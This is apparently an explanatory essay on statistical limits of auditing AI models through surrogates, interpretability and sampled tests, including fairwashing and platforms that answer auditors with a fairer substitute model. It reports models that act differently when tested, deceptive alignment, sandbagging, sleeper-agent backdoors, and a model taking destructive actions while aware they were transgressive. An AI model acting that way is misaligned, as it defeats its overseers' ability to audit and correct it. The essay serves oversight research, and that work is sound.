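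Swapping the two models gives a lower limit, $P(f \text{ harmful}) \ge P(g \text{ harmful}) - d$. If the surrogate is harmful on 5% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 1.3%, the network must be harmful on at least 3.7%. An auditor can therefore use a surrogate that agrees moderately well with the network to show that a common problem exists, but not to rule out a rare one.

An auditor often cares about one category of inputs, such as requests about weapons. If the category makes up a share $q$ of all inputs, the network's harm rate within it can be as high as $d/q$.

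| Agreement | Highest possible harm rate over all inputs | Within a category of 5% of inputs | Within a category of 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 98.7% | 1.3% | 26% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The published rates also measure agreement only on the most likely next token, while a harmful answer usually takes many tokens. If the models agreed on 98.7% of tokens and the disagreements were independent, only 27% of 100-token answers would match throughout. Without assuming independence, the upper bound on the share of answers with a mismatch is 100 × 1.3% = 130%, so every answer could contain one.

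Language models usually sample each token according to its probability, so an unlikely token can appear even when the two models agree on the most likely one. The KL divergence accounts for this. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence for the complete output averages $K$ over inputs, the two harm rates differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. With a divergence of 0.02, they differ by at most 10 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 1 point requires a divergence a hundred times smaller.

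To estimate $d$, the auditor has to run the network on a sample of prompts, which gives her the network's own answers. If the surrogate never gives a harmful answer, every harmful answer from the network is also a disagreement, so there can't be more harmful answers than disagreements. Counting the harmful answers directly therefore gives at least as good a limit on the network's rate of harmful answers, without the surrogate.

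A surrogate can still improve on direct testing if somebody has proved that $d$ is small for all inputs, or if comparing two answers is much easier than judging one. For example, an expert might need a day to find a subtle flaw in a piece of code, while a computer can check at once whether two pieces of code are identical. Otherwise, the main reason to study a surrogate is to learn how the network produces its answers and which inputs deserve a closer look.

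### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor runs the network on $n$ independent inputs and sees no harmful output. If the true harm rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. She can exclude, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this probability is below 5%, which leaves

$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A service that answers a million requests a day could stay within that limit and still give 1,000 harmful answers a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, an auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

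Agreement rates have the same sampling error. The 98.7% agreement rate corresponds to about two mismatches in 150 prompts. That is an observed disagreement rate of 1.3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 4%. This limit assumes that the prompts were independent, and they followed only three templates.

If the auditor only samples the surrogate's behaviour, she has to add the limit on its harm rate to the limit on how often it disagrees with the network. Suppose the surrogate passes 3,000 tests and then matches the network on 3,000 other inputs. Each limit is 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the network's harm rate is at most 0.2%, with 90% confidence. If the network itself passed 3,000 tests, the limit would be 0.1% with 95% confidence.

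These limits apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so they don't cover prompts that an attacker chooses. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests also provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 separate requests. A language model might also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. If it does, even a perfect result describes only its behaviour in tests.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gives this kind of failure as a reason to study those mechanisms. It argues that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

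### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

A company under audit has a reason to present a flattering surrogate. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a readable surrogate can match an unfair model reasonably well and still look much less unfair. The paper measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a given prediction.

| Prediction and groups | Agreement with the model | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the surrogate |
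|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending, by race | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

They also used a tool that ranks features by their importance to a model's predictions. On the income data, gender ranked second for the original model and last for the surrogate. An auditor who had only the surrogate would conclude that gender hardly mattered.

The disagreement bound limits how much unfairness a surrogate can hide. If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the rates at which the surrogate disagrees with the model in the two groups, the unfairness of the surrogate and that of the model differ by at most $d_0 + d_1$. On the income data, the two unfairness values differed by 0.072. If the groups were the same size, a surrogate could hide that much by disagreeing with the model on only 3.6% of people. If one group made up 10% of the people and all the disagreements were in that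 group, 0.72% would be enough, so overall agreement could be above 99%.

An auditor should therefore ask how well the surrogate matches the model within each group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* measured differences in this agreement between subgroups and links them closely to the risk of fairwashing.

A follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, covered four datasets and several types of model. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the model still agreed with it on more than 92% of cases in the income data, 96% in the bank marketing data, 81% in the reoffending data and 90% in the credit default data. The credit result is less alarming than it looks, because those models were only slightly unfair to begin with, at 0.01 to 0.04. The reoffending models were the most unfair, at 0.14 to 0.31, and their surrogates had the lowest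 agreement, as the bound would suggest.

An auditor can't reliably expose such a surrogate by testing it on new people or waiting until the company updates its model. The surrogate's agreement with the model and its apparent fairness mostly stayed about the same on people its makers hadn't seen. One surrogate that agreed with a neural network on 95% of cases also agreed with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. An auditor can't identify the surrogate from its fidelity score either, because surrogates made without any concern for fairness scored only slightly higher.

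The follow-up suggests calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that match the model about equally well. If the range is wide, the apparent fairness of any one surrogate tells an auditor little about the model. The range was wider for the model predicting income than for the one predicting reoffending, so the income model was easier to misrepresent.

These surrogates can mislead only an auditor who has no access to the model. If she could query it, she could measure its unfairness directly.

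### Checking against an independent source

Even an auditor who can send queries may not reach the model that the public uses. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a platform that gives auditors a special interface and could answer their queries with a different, fairer model. If the auditor has no other source of information, she can't detect a substitute that passes the fairness test, however many queries she sends.

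They propose comparing the interface with a source that the platform can't tailor to the auditor, such as the website that ordinary users see. If she can match the two sources perfectly, a single mismatch reveals the substitution. Usually she can't. For example, the interface might ask for an applicant's gender while the public form has only a name, so she has to guess the gender from the name. Suppose she matches the sources correctly with probability $p$. If the platform is honest, mismatches occur at rate $1-p$. If it has changed a share $\gamma$ of the answers, they occur at rate

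$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p).$$

With $p = 94.2\%$ and 127 cross-checks, the auditor expects about 7 mismatches from an honest platform and about 43 from one that changed 32% of its answers. If she raises the alarm only above about 12 mismatches, she will accuse an honest platform at most 5% of the time.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on a simulated platform that accepted women at 0.24 times the rate of men. To appear fair, the platform had to raise this ratio to 0.8, a threshold from US employment guidelines, by reversing 32% of its refusals of women. For instance, if it accepted 50 of every 100 men and 12 of every 100 women, it would have to accept 28 of the 88 women it had refused, bringing the total to 40.

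They report a 70% chance of detecting this with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. Their formula gives nearly 100%, perhaps partly because it treats the 32% as a share of all answers, although only women's refusals changed. The lower figure is safer for planning an audit.

With about 340 cross-checks, the reported chance of detecting the platform's deception rose to 100%. But the margin of error on the fairness ratio was then 0.57, too large for the auditor to tell how unfair the platform was.

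They also derive a budget meant to guarantee detection, but it relies on a formula for the smallest manipulation that a single-source auditor would miss. As printed, that formula gives a negative rate for any fairness threshold below 1. The cross-check doesn't depend on this formula. For a known $p$ and an assumed $\gamma$, the chance of detection is a standard calculation.

The cross-check works only if the platform can't recognise the auditor when she uses the public website. She also has to get $p$ from outside the platform, because a platform that understated $p$ could pass off its changes as matching errors.

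Similar precautions make sense for surrogates of language models. If a developer supplies the surrogate, the test prompts and the agreement score, all of an outside auditor's evidence comes from that developer. She needs her own prompts and access to the deployed network to check the score.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

If a surrogate's outputs always match the network's, an auditor can use the surrogate to rule out a harmful output from the network, but not a mechanism inside it. For example, the four-unit surrogate for the four-input network has no unit that checks whether the inputs $a$ and $b$ differ, while the network has two. An auditor who searched the surrogate for such a comparison would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't make one.

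Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers find no deception circuit in a surrogate, they can conclude only that they didn't find one in the surrogate, which Barez and colleagues consider far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical. A surrogate may also contain circuits that the network lacks, so researchers also need to check whether the circuits they find exist in the network.

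It is much easier to check that a mechanism is present than that it is absent. An auditor who finds a suspicious mechanism in the surrogate can alter the corresponding part of the network and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. A few successful experiments are good evidence that the mechanism matters on the inputs tested. A claim of absence has to hold for every part of the network, every combination of parts and every input.

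To see how much an unsuccessful search should reassure an auditor, suppose she starts out thinking there is a probability $\pi$ that the network contains some harmful mechanism. Let $c$ be the chance that her search would find the mechanism if it existed. If she finds nothing, and the search never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

$$\frac{\pi(1-c)}{1-\pi c}.$$

| Chance that the search would find the mechanism | Probability before the search | Probability after finding nothing |
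|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% |

The share of the network that she examined may overestimate $c$. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, though one could still exist in the other 70%. Here $c$ could be much lower than 30%, because autoencoders tend to learn common features first, so a mechanism that is rarely active is more likely to end up in the unexplained part.

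The auditor might also examine part of the mechanism without recognising it. In another of their examples, a safety team inspects the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, but features with harmless descriptions contribute to the deception. The share of the mechanism examined is hard to define because unexplained variance, influence from error nodes and unexplained prompts are different quantities. Barez and colleagues assume in their example that someone can measure it.

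One way to estimate $c$ is to run the search on models with a deliberately planted mechanism. Researchers have done something similar with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until they receive a trigger, and Barez and colleagues report that the hidden behaviour was detectable from the activations. If a method found the planted mechanism in 18 of 20 models, $c$ would be about 0.9 for mechanisms of that kind. It could be lower for mechanisms that arose on their own during training. It could also fall over time, because capable models may learn to represent information in ways that a known method misses.

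Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state with every result what share of the behaviours, features or computations they analysed, and limit their claim to that share. For example, they could claim that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Barez and colleagues also suggest developing a theory that bounds how much the internal computations of a network and its surrogate can differ at a given reconstruction error. Such a theory could limit differences in mechanisms as the disagreement bound limits differences in outputs.

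### How much weight should partial explanations carry?

Partial explanations can help an auditor find problems, because the auditor can follow up a lead without knowing what else the surrogate missed. LIME's approximate explanation of the atheism classifier pointed to the word "Posting", and simple counting then confirmed the flaw. Barez and colleagues add that waiting for complete understanding could delay useful systems and draw money away from safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips.

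It is less clear that current tools find problems that ordinary testing would miss. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents investigated other models and gained no clear advantage from mechanistic tools such as activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). For audits, their survey lists behavioural tests, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and automated auditing by language models as promising, but it suggests sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery for monitoring models in use.

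Many safety questions are about whether something is absent from a model, such as a hidden goal. An auditor who accepts a claim of absence only when she knows the surrogate's coverage will have to reject most such claims about large language models, but lowering the standard wouldn't make the evidence stronger. Behavioural tests can't prove absence either, but they can limit how often a behaviour is likely to occur on a stated kind of input. For example, if 3,000 randomly sampled inputs of that kind all give clean results, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

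Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one source of evidence among several, alongside behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal verification. How much each source adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal analysis misses half. Together they miss 5% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if the internal analysis misses every model that the tests miss.

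Behavioural tests and autoencoders probably miss some of the same problems, because unusual inputs are scarce both in test sets and in the text used to train autoencoders. Internal analysis is more likely to add information when a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, since its activations may show this even though its answers look normal. Interpretability is therefore most useful for checking whether the other tests can be trusted.

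### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports using interpretability in its assessment of the model. It experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Tests had already revealed the actions. The internal analysis added a claim of presence, namely that the model represented the actions as transgressive while taking them. That claim depends on the researchers having interpreted the activations correctly, but they don't need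 to have explained the rest of the model.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". If such a feature is active during a suspicious action, the auditor has a useful lead. If none is active, the autoencoder may have missed the relevant feature, or the network may have represented it in another layer.

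In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, about five of the roughly 40 pages of the alignment assessment cover analyses of the model's internals. These appear under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", next to a section on whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests. The executive summary rates the overall alignment risk as very low and cites behavioural audits and the monitoring of internal use, but not these analyses. Their placement and their absence from the summary suggest that their main purpose is to check the other evidence.

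The summary carefully states only that monitoring "surfaced no instances" of deliberate underperformance, malicious actions or evasion of oversight. Readers still need to know how often the monitoring would have caught such behaviour.

Anthropic also publishes longer arguments that resemble safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 builds on three claims about what to expect from earlier models and the training process, what the alignment assessment found, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts with the first two of these claims. Under the second claim, both reports assert the absence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in a heading.

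An argument that uses several kinds of evidence is safer than one that relies on a surrogate alone, but those kinds of evidence may share a weakness. For instance, experience with earlier models is independent evidence only if the assessments of those models didn't miss the same kinds of problems.

According to Barez and colleagues, the field still lacks widely accepted standards for evaluating interpretability methods. A single fidelity threshold would be hard to justify because the agreement an auditor needs depends on the context of use. If one harmful output in 1,000 is acceptable and the auditor relies on a harmless surrogate to show that the network meets this limit, the surrogate must disagree with the network on at most 0.1% of the relevant inputs. Establishing this takes about 3,000 comparisons without a mismatch. If the acceptable rate is one in a million, it takes about three million.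 Requiring 99% agreement would be too weak in both cases.
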